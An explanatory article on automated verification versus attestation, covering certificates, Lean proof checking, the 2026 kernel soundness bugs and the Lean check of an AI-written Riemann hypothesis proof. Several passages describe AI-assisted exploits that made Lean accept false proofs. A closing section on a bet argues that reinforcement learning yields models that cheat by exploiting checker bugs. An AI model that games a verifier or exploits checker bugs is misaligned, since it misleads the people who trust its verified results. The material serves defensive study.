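# Automated verification and reviewer attestation in checking AI outputs and research claims

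## Two ways to check a piece of work

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is right before anyone builds on it. The work may be a mathematical proof, a computer program, an AI system's answer to a test question or a table in a scientific paper. Broadly, people can either test the work with a procedure that gives everyone the same result or rely on someone who has looked at it and vouches for it. Most checking combines the two.

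Anyone who can multiply can check in a minute that 8051 = 83 × 97, whether the claim came from a number theorist or from a program that guesses at random. Finding the factors can take longer. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls having five minutes to factor 8051 in a school contest and running out of time while looking for a clever method. (One is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or 83 × 97.) He adds that mathematicians can get by without proving that their factoring method works in general, because a claimed factor is so easy to check.

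Now suppose someone else says, "I looked at this number carefully and it is composite", meaning that it has a factor other than 1 and itself. The statement is true, but it comes with neither factors to multiply nor a proof to follow. A listener could divide 8051 by each prime in turn and find that 83, the twenty-third, is a factor, but that would be redoing the work. Otherwise, the listener has to judge whether the speaker is careful and honest. A proof would let other people check the claim even without the factors. Pomerance recounts that mathematicians had proved 2²⁵¹ − 1 composite about a century before a Cray computer finished factoring it in 1984.

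The multiplication is a *producer-independent check*, which anyone can run on the work itself and whose result does not depend on who or what made the work. The careful look is an *attestation*, a statement by a person, an organisation or a model that a piece of work is right, which others accept because they trust whoever makes it. Standards bodies use the word in much the same way. The *attestation* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something meets specified requirements. It also lists a narrower sense from computer security, in which a device signs measurements stored in its hardware. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), from the international electrotechnical vocabulary, separates attestations by the producer from those by an outside party, and notes that the assurance an attestation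 gives is not in itself a legal guarantee.

### Telling them apart

In most cases, we can tell the two kinds of check apart by asking whether the verdict could change if the same work had a different name on it, or if a different checker assessed it. If neither change could affect the verdict, the check is producer-independent. If either could, the check is at least partly an attestation.

Checking the product 83 × 97 gives the same result whoever calculated it and whoever checks it, but the result of peer review depends on both. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited researchers to review the same paper under different author names. 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when a Nobel laureate was the only author shown, 65% when it was a little-known author, and 48% when no name was shown. Hiding the name removes its influence, but the result still depends on the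 reviewer. With 48% recommending rejection, two reviewers picked at random would have disagreed about rejecting the paper roughly half the time.

Automating a check does not guarantee that it passes. Grading by a language model is automatic, but in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they, or a model from the same family, had produced it. With some checks, outsiders cannot try the swaps at all. If a company runs a fully mechanical grader on its own servers and publishes the score, everyone else has to trust the company's report.

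### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, divide any check into three objects. The *claim* is what the author states. The *artefact* is what goes into the checker, such as a formal theorem, a program or a statistical script. The *verdict* is what comes out, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A good tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim, so a correct verdict can be about something the author never said.

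Even 8051 has room for this. Multiplying 83 by 97 establishes the equation, and with it that 8051 is composite. Someone who announced the *prime* factorisation claimed more, and the multiplication leaves open whether 83 and 97 are prime. (They are.)

Eigner and colleagues give a better example from a trial run of their own system. The claim was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places, so the claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37 and true if the author was rounding to two places. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. Only the author can say which version was meant. In statistics, too, the version checked can differ from the claim, as when the script drops different data points or runs a different test from the ones in the paper.

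### What a verdict rests on

The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be right for its verdict to be reliable, such as the checker, the specification and the machine. Even a multiplication has a trusted base, since whoever does it must copy the digits correctly and know how to carry, or use a working calculator.

The main advantage of producer-independent checks is that they do not require trusting the method that found the answer. Eigner and colleagues recommend pairing an untrusted finder with a small trusted checker. A bug in the finder can garble a correct result so that it fails the check, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false statement. The computer scientist George Necula applied the idea to software in 1997 with *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run.

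Much can still remain in the trusted base. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which follows Necula's design, proposes a formal language in which AI systems would write up scientific arguments. It acknowledges that the checker's acceptance does not establish that the encoded claims are true, that the evidence is accurate, that the rules for weighing it are suitable, or that the formal version matches the prose. People have to vouch for all of that. The checker must also be trusted. In *About Trust and Proof*, Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller (2024) note that even carefully designed proof checkers have had errors, usually ones that let a user prove something false. We usually say that trust requires proof, and they argue that proof also requires trust, because formal proofs are so long that only programs can check them, and programs can be wrong.

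The specification for multiplying two numbers is ordinary arithmetic, which nobody disputes. Software may instead be checked against a set of tests that an engineer believed covered what the customer wanted, and running those tests, however many times, cannot confirm that the engineer was right.

### A matter of degree

The two kinds of check overlap, and much depends on who reruns what. If someone reports a test result and nobody else reruns the test, the result is an attestation, however mechanical the test was, because the reader has only the reporter's word that the test ran on this work with this outcome. *Formal Reasoning using Distributed Assertions* (Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, makes the point about mathematics that to claim a formally proved result is to say that some trustworthy agent ran the right tools correctly. The size of a proof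 can have the same effect. The computer proof that settled a problem known as Schur Number Five takes up two petabytes (two million gigabytes), so nearly everybody will take it on trust, though anybody may check it in principle.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) grade mathematical arguments by how well they have been checked. The levels, from lowest to highest, are: no complete check, a check by the authors or their collaborators, a check by an outside expert, and formal verification relative to a trusted base. An ordinary published paper sits roughly at the level of an author check, though readers can rarely tell which steps the authors checked. Tian and Narayanan grade the checking separately from how the result was found, and they grade the whole argument by its least-checked essential step. A theorem therefore stays at the lowest level if nobody has checked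 the reasoning that reduces it to a computation, even if the computation has an exact certificate.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) presents a six-level scale for numerical research, with attestation at the top. At level 3, researchers publish instructions for regenerating their results, along with hashes (short digital fingerprints of the files) so that others can compare a rerun with the original byte by byte. At level 6, trusted outsiders have stated publicly that they rebuilt the analysis with several AI agents and got results within tolerances the researchers had published beforehand. Ranking attestation above a rerun that anyone can do is reasonable, because the option to rerun gives readers little assurance if no one has used it, and level 6 keeps everything the lower levels require. Barnes cautions that a level 6 result may still be false, since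 the observations may be corrupt or all the agents may have introduced the same bug.

### Signed assertions

Al Wardani and colleagues built the Distributed Assertion Management Framework (DAMF), which keeps the two kinds of check visibly separate. When one proof system needs a theorem from another, the cautious approach is to import the whole proof and check it again. DAMF offers an alternative for users who are willing to trust somebody else's check. Its basic unit is the *assertion*, a signed claim of the form "K says P". K is an agent, typically a person or an online checking service, who signs with a private cryptographic key. P is a theorem together with the lemmas it depends on and a *mode*, which usually names the tool that produced it. An agent who leaves the mode empty takes full responsibility.

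The signature shows that the holder of K's key made this statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The mode does not show that the tool ever ran, and only the agent can vouch for that. Each user therefore keeps a list of agents to believe and may, for instance, accept an agent's results from the proof assistant Coq but refuse its results from any other tool.

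Their worked example is a theorem about the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, counting from the zeroth), which says that the nth one equals n² only when n is 0, 1 or 12. They wanted the theorem in a proof system called Abella, which has little built-in arithmetic. They used Coq to prove that the nth Fibonacci number is larger than n² from n = 13 onwards, and an engine for the programming language λProlog to compute the values up to n = 12. They translated both results into Abella's language by hand, and each translation became a separate assertion with an empty mode, since no tool had made it. Abella then had to check only that the theorem followed from the translated results. Anyone who accepts the theorem this way is trusting Coq, the λProlog engine, Abella, the translations and the people behind them, and a companion program can print the list of agents and tools. If a lemma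 later turns out to be false, the same records show who signed it.

None of this makes an attestation more reliable, but it keeps the reader from mistaking one for a proof checked by their own system.

### How much of the accepted work is right

Checks of either kind can fail in two directions. A *false acceptance* passes work that is wrong, and a *false rejection* fails work that is right. People who use a check usually care most about a further number, the share of accepted work that is right. Let p be the share of submissions that are right, s the chance that right work passes, and f the chance that wrong work passes. Then

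share of accepted work that is right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the correct work that passes, and the denominator is all the work that passes. If p = 0.10, s = 0.95 and f = 0.02, then out of 1,000 submissions, 100 are correct and 95 of those pass, while 900 are wrong and 18 of those pass. Of the 113 accepted submissions, 95 are correct, or about 84%. About one in six is therefore wrong, even though the checker rejects 98% of the wrong work.

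With numbers like these, the share of accepted work that is right depends mostly on p and f. The share falls to 32% if only 1% of submissions are right and rises to 98% if half are. At p = 0.10, a checker that never rejected right work (s = 1) would still reach only 85%, whereas cutting f to 0.002 would raise the share to 98%. If f is zero, everything accepted is right no matter how bad the producer is, so a correct factorisation is as good from a random guesser as from Pomerance.

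Repeated attempts cannot raise the chance of a right answer above the share given by the formula. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) considers an AI system that generates N candidate answers to a problem and submits one chosen at random from those the checker accepted. The chance that the submitted answer is right equals that share multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes. With the same figures for p, s and f, this is 9.5% for one attempt, 59% for ten and 84% for fifty. It never goes higher, because by then some candidate almost always passes, and further attempts do not make an accepted candidate more likely to be right.

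Many real checks do worse than 0.95 and 0.02. *VerifierBench* (2026) measured how well 19 AI models write programs that check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs passed between 21% and 70% of the right work and rejected between 79% and 96% of the wrong work. If a hypothetical checker had the best figure on both counts, about 68% of the work it passed at p = 0.10 would be right.

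The error rate f also depends on who wrote the work, not only on the checker. Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming problems that wrong solutions pass the tests more often when a more capable model wrote them. A given program gets the same verdict whoever wrote it, but a more capable model's mistakes are harder to catch, so an error rate measured on last year's models may be too low for this year's.

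Checking has become pressing because AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, which Eigner and colleagues think is already more than human referees could read in any reasonable time. Barnes describes the same problem in scientific programming, where an agent writes thousands of lines of working code in minutes and a researcher may then need days or weeks to be convinced that the code is right. Eigner and colleagues expect that software will do most of whatever checking gets done, and that AI agents will increasingly run it.

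## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

A factorisation is easy to check because it contains everything needed to check it, but most answers do not. If a program reports that the determinant of a large matrix (a single number calculated from a square table of numbers) is 4, the 4 alone is not enough to check the result. The program can also supply a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes the result easy to check.

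People don't need to trust a program that produces a certificate with its result, because a small trusted checker uses the certificate to check the result. The program can use any method, including guesswork, and people can switch to a better or more unusual method without having to trust anything new.

### Checking a matrix product

Sometimes a result can be checked efficiently without a certificate. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, and checking the product by redoing it takes just as many. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test. Given A, B and a claimed product C, the test sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. It then computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two are equal for every r, so the test never rejects a correct product.

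Suppose someone claims that the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row, is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. Each round of the check picks a random vector r with entries 0 or 1 and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7), and A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43). The wrong answer passes because this r multiplies the column containing the error by zero. The error shows up with (1, 1) and (0, 1) but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0), so one round catches it half the time.

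Any wrong answer passes a round with a chance of at most one half. If C is wrong, the error matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some column j. In that entry's row, the difference between A(Br) and Cr is d·rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, the totals for rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 differ by d, so at most one of them can be zero, and the coin flip is equally likely to give either value of rⱼ. After k independent rounds, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a million. For thousand-by-thousand matrices, a round needs about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the product.

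In the earlier formula for the share of accepted work that is right, s is 1 and f is at most 2⁻ᵏ. If only 10% of submitted products were right, at least 99% of those accepted after ten rounds would be right. The bound holds for every possible wrong answer, so unlike with ordinary software tests, mistakes don't become harder to catch as the producer becomes more capable.

The check works only if the producer settles on C before anyone picks r. A producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* addresses this problem for determinants computed by an untrusted AI system. The solver announces the determinant before the checker chooses a random prime p. The solver must then send a certificate showing that the announced value leaves the right remainder when divided by p. A solver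 who knew p in advance could announce the true determinant plus p, which leaves the same remainder. When p is random, a wrong value passes only if p divides the error, and few primes do. The checker's work for an n × n matrix grows roughly as n², so checking takes little longer than reading the matrix.

This kind of exchange convinces only the person who picked the prime. To produce a certificate that anyone can check later, the solver can derive the "random" choices from a hash of what it has already committed to, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. Changing the answer changes the hash, and with it the choices, so the solver cannot tailor the answer to them. Kaltofen also suggests a public server that records the time of each commitment before giving out random bits.

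### Proofs as certificates

For a theorem, the certificate is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, writing one was very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

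Nobody can read 13 million lines, so readers have to rely on the checker. The *De Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is that a program small enough for people to inspect should be able to check every formal proof. The core checker in Peano Lab, a teaching system, is 234 lines long. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes certificates as data that carry no authority. Anyone can write down a tree of symbols that purports to prove 2 + 2 = 5, but it establishes nothing unless the checker can match each node with a rule of logic.

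The checker has to run separately from the tools that build the proof, and it needs its own copy of the original goal. A 2026 audit of Lambda Lab, a sister project of Peano Lab, found four defects that together let the proof-building interface report success on Peirce's law, which cannot be proved in constructive logic. The developers had relied on the interface's report that the proof was complete. In Peano Lab, the session keeps the statement the user first typed, and the checker compares the finished proof with that statement, whatever the interface reports.

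Another design, which goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, doesn't need to store proofs. Programs can create an object of type "theorem" only by calling a few trusted functions, one for each rule of inference, so every theorem must have come from those rules. The HOL family of proof assistants and Isabelle work this way. Lean stores its proofs, which takes a lot of memory but lets other programs recheck them.

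### A Lean proof from start to finish

Here is a complete Lean theorem:

`theorem double_even (n : Nat) : (n + n) % 2 = 0 := by omega`

The part before `:=` states that for every natural number n, n + n leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. The part after it is the proof script, which uses `omega`, a *tactic*, or program that searches for proofs in whole-number arithmetic. Lean runs the script and builds a *proof term*, a full record of which rule applies to what. The *kernel*, Lean's small trusted checker, then checks that every step in the term is legal and that the last one proves this statement. A bug in `omega` may cause it to find no proof, or to produce a bad one that the kernel rejects.

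The next step is to run `#print axioms double_even`, which lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem rests on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. The list also shows whether an author has left a gap with the placeholder `sorry` or assumed the result as a new axiom.

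The list of axioms a theorem uses can change even when the theorem does not. *The Footprint Moved*, an audit by the website Artificial Wasteland of its own 26 Lean files, describes a one-line theorem that used two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0. Nobody had edited the file, but the new release proved a routine fact differently. Users also need to check the specific theorem they care about, because a newer command, `lake check`, lists the axioms used anywhere in a project, including Lean's own core library. It listed all three for a test project whose only theorem used none.

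All of this happens inside Lean, where a hostile author could interfere. Lean files can run programs while they compile. Users add notation and tactics this way, but such a program could also tamper with the Lean process or other files on the machine. A cautious reader therefore exports the proof to a data file that contains every definition, statement and proof term but no executable code. Independent checkers can read this file. They include nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean.

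These programs can establish that the file contains valid proofs, but the reader also needs to know that one of those proofs is of the right theorem. A tool called comparator checks this. The reader writes a *challenge* file that gives the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the author supplies a *solution* file with the same statement and a proof. The tool compiles both in a sandbox, which limits what the files can do to the machine, and exports them. It then checks that every definition behind the statement is identical in the two exports, so a solution that redefined "even" would fail. Finally, it checks that the solution uses only permitted axioms and runs it through the kernel.

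Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, lists what the user must trust. The challenge file and everything it imports must be sound, and nobody may have compiled the solution on that machine beforehand, since the solution could have altered the challenge during compilation. The sandbox must be secure. The kernel must be correct or, if the user also turns on nanoda, at least one of the two must be. The user must also trust the operating system and the hardware.

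Comparator is weaker when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to define a statement S and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer for S is "true" or "false", but a solver can define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove the equivalence in one step, and pass every automated check. The documentation therefore requires a further reviewer, possibly a person, for all challenges of this kind.

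Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to show which checks catch which tricks. All seven compile, though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms each proof depends on exposed two of the tricks. Another file bypassed the kernel, and only a fresh run through the kernel rejected it. Three others used misleading definitions and passed every automated check, including nanoda, so only someone who read the definitions would notice the trick.

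### Buzzard's four questions

About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Some people assumed that the Lean-checked papers must be right, and others that Lean's bugs made the checking worthless. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, disagreed with both camps on his blog, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

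1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A person has to check whether the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper. This is often easy for someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but it can require reading thousands of lines of definitions. For some of OpenAI's papers, the Lean code does not state the main theorem.

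Large proofs can be hard to compile. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Small projects can also fail to compile. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and only one of its 25 sets of instructions specified which release to use.

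Comparator and the axiom list check whether the code proves the theorem as stated, and independent checkers check whether it exploits a kernel bug. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run all the tests when Buzzard wrote on 12 November, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained mathematics library, already contained the statement of the hypothesis: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are the "trivial" zeros, and 1 is excluded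 because the ordinary zeta function has no value there.

The number theorist Andrew Sutherland spent that day running checks with the help of an AI coding agent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the following results by 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules (files) | No errors | Finished 16:43 |
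| Running every module through Lean's kernel again | All accepted | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche comparing the theorems with the challenge file | All five match | Finished 21:19 |
| lean4lean, module by module | All accepted | Finished about 21:55 |
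| Lean's own kernel on the exported proof | Still running | One thread only |
| comparator, complete run | Still running | – |

The five theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and the same result for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five use only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered the definitions the statement relies on.

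A few runs ended in neither acceptance nor rejection, and counting them as failures would have wrongly rejected the proof. Five modules reached lean4lean's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, though a newer version of con-leche did.

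The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which went through Buzzard's questions one by one. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's official kernel had now accepted the export, as had con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers written in various programming languages.

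People still had to vouch for the statement, which no program could have done for them. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version. The risk here was small because the statement is only two lines long, it was in Mathlib before the proof appeared, and Mathlib also proves standard facts about its zeta function that a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy. A theorem that needed thousands of lines of new definitions would depend much more on careful human reading.

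Most readers also have to take the computer runs on trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they "hereby certify" the statement and the proof. This is an attestation, but an unusually easy one to test, because Sutherland published the export, its hash and the commands to run. The file unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and comparator needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory to process it. The quickest independent check, with con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes and takes under four minutes on 64 threads. A laptop can't handle that, but a university could easily afford a machine that can, and anyone who doubted the result could have rented one the same day.

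### The kernel bugs of 2026

The communities used so many checkers because Lean's kernel had failed that summer. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. No one has proved this or found a counterexample. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof.

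de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.) Lean lets users define new types of data in terms of one another, and the kernel converts the more complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. In some cases the conversion dropped a piece of the definition that the kernel had not yet checked, and a nonsensical piece could slip through. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Any theorem whatever follows from `False`, so the bug could have "proved" anything. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

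nanoda did not have this bug. It did check the piece that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated flaw of its own meant that it failed to verify a name there, and Kumar's file contained an expression that got past that faulty check too. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, but the file had passed a slightly older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel, because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

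An earlier stage of Lean catches the bad definition if it is written in ordinary Lean, so Kumar's file used a program to hand it straight to the kernel. Some users suggested banning such programs, but de Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or change its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from any other part of Lean.

People found more bugs within weeks, many with the help of AI. A few days before the Collatz file appeared, Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), that bug did not affect people who used comparator. OpenAI then lent the Lean developers an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, and a possible sixth.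 Two of the five could get past comparator if the user had not also turned on an independent checker.

Other proof assistants had similar trouble. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the independent Lean checkers and other proof assistants, and attributes it to AI models becoming very good at finding them. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says Rocq (formerly Coq) has had a number of soundness bugs in its kernel's code for recursive functions, another complicated feature that the kernel handles itself.

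Lean also had a weak point outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reported a bug in a basic Lean function that extracts part of a text string. The function gave wrong results at extremely large positions, and Ilunga's colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits used the bug to make Lean show a tiny, meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. They had found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

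### When a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, concludes that storing proofs is not worth the overhead. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda also accepted the invalid proof. He would rather put less in the kernel. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, developers derive recursive functions and new data types from a few simple axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a false theorem. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone concerned mainly with soundness, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

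Paulson wrote on 30 July, and two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught every kernel bug found with OpenAI's system. Nobody had used those bugs to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker has ever stopped a false theorem. But if someone had tried, nanoda would have rejected the proof. Paulson's case for small kernels holds either way, because complicated kernel features caused the Collatz bug and many others.

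How much a second checker adds depends on whether it fails on the same proofs as the first. If two checkers each accept one wrong proof in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, about one wrong proof in a million gets past both. But if one is a port of the other and has the same bugs, one in a thousand still gets past both, and the second checker adds nothing. This happened with the Collatz bug, which lean4lean shared with the checker it was ported from.

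This arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. Someone trying to cheat will search for a wrong proof that every checker accepts, and Kumar's file shows that two quite different bugs can be enough if one proof triggers both. Each further checker still makes the search harder, provided users keep all of them up to date. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs and one of them already had a fix.

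In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean comes with four additional checkers and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which might otherwise lead to a wrong verdict. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 checkers by December.

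### A checker with its own proof

Adding checkers makes it less likely that a bug gets through, but only a proof that a checker is correct can show that it has no bugs left. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years, but in the summer of 2026 it did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, decided to look for a quicker way.

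On 30 July Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a proof checker that would justify each step as it went. For instance, whenever it replaced one expression with another, it would also prove in set theory that the two had the same meaning. Every proof it accepted would have come with a certificate in a simpler logic, though this would have shown nothing about the program in general. After a few weeks the checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

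Its successor, con-leche, has one proof that covers every run. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a body of mathematics, that mathematics has a model in set theory, meaning a way to interpret its definitions as sets so that all its theorems hold. `False` holds in no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the Collatz bug and answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with roughly two thirds as many machine instructions as the official kernel.

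The proof of correctness has a trusted base too. Lean's official kernel checked it, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the models is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The assumption is not exotic. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a type theory like Lean's into standard set theory with some very large infinite sets added. Someone also has to read the correctness theorem and confirm that it means what the developers think, the same job as vetting the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

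The proof covers con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the compiled program, and nobody has proved Lean's compiler correct. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. If a bug in Lean's compiler made con-leche accept a false proof, Rust's compiler would be very unlikely to have the same bug, so de Moura recommends using both programs. A mistake in the algorithm would affect both, but the proof covers the algorithm.

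Size is the next difficulty. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines, and users have begun to propose libraries of over a billion. Independent checkers currently have to read a whole project at once from a text file, which will not work at that scale. The developers want compact files and checkers that process only what has changed.

### A bet on the next false proof

Anyone who looked through Kumar's file could find the trick, and few people would have believed a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture anyway. A false proof that survives close inspection is more worrying. Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether one will appear within a year. To count, the proof must be AI-generated and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on it in public discussion, and finding the flaw must take at least 48 hours.

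The one who expects such a proof bases this on how companies train AI models. Lean clearly accepts or rejects every attempt, which makes it attractive for reinforcement learning, where a model practises whatever earns a reward. In his view, this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and a model rewarded for exploiting Lean's bugs would become good at it. He adds that outsiders do not know whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or found some because a model in training was already exploiting them. Breitner has seen no sign of this so far, and the only AI agents he knows to have attacked Lean were instructed to.

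The other bettor also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks Lean experts will spot a false proof in time. Exploits tend to be fragile. The malformed definition in the Collatz file, for example, causes an error when written as ordinary Lean code. Experts can also check an exported proof repeatedly with any tool, since the file contains nothing that could run and interfere with them. An exploit would have to look normal in all of those checks. He worries more about a small exploit buried in a very large project, because AI systems can easily produce 100 million lines.

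The bet also covers a valid proof whose statement differs subtly from the theorem people think it proves. Better kernels would not prevent this, and the bettor who trusts the experts admits he has thought less about this route than about the others.

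## Whether the checked statement is the claim

On the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more.

The main part of the definition, `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, means that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It covers all a, b, c and n in `ℕ`, the natural numbers. The definition compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition should have required a, b and c to be positive.

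Anyone who tried to prove this statement would get stuck, because it is false. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof goes through and nothing looks wrong. This definition could cause the same problem if someone used it as an assumption. A false assumption implies everything, so "if Fermat's Last Theorem holds, then X" would be provable for any X.

An artefact has *statement fidelity* if it means the same as the author's claim. According to Eigner and colleagues, the two must have the same objects, the same quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") in the same order, the same hypotheses, and the same conclusion, including all its numbers. The presuppositions must also agree, which means that everything the claim mentions must exist.

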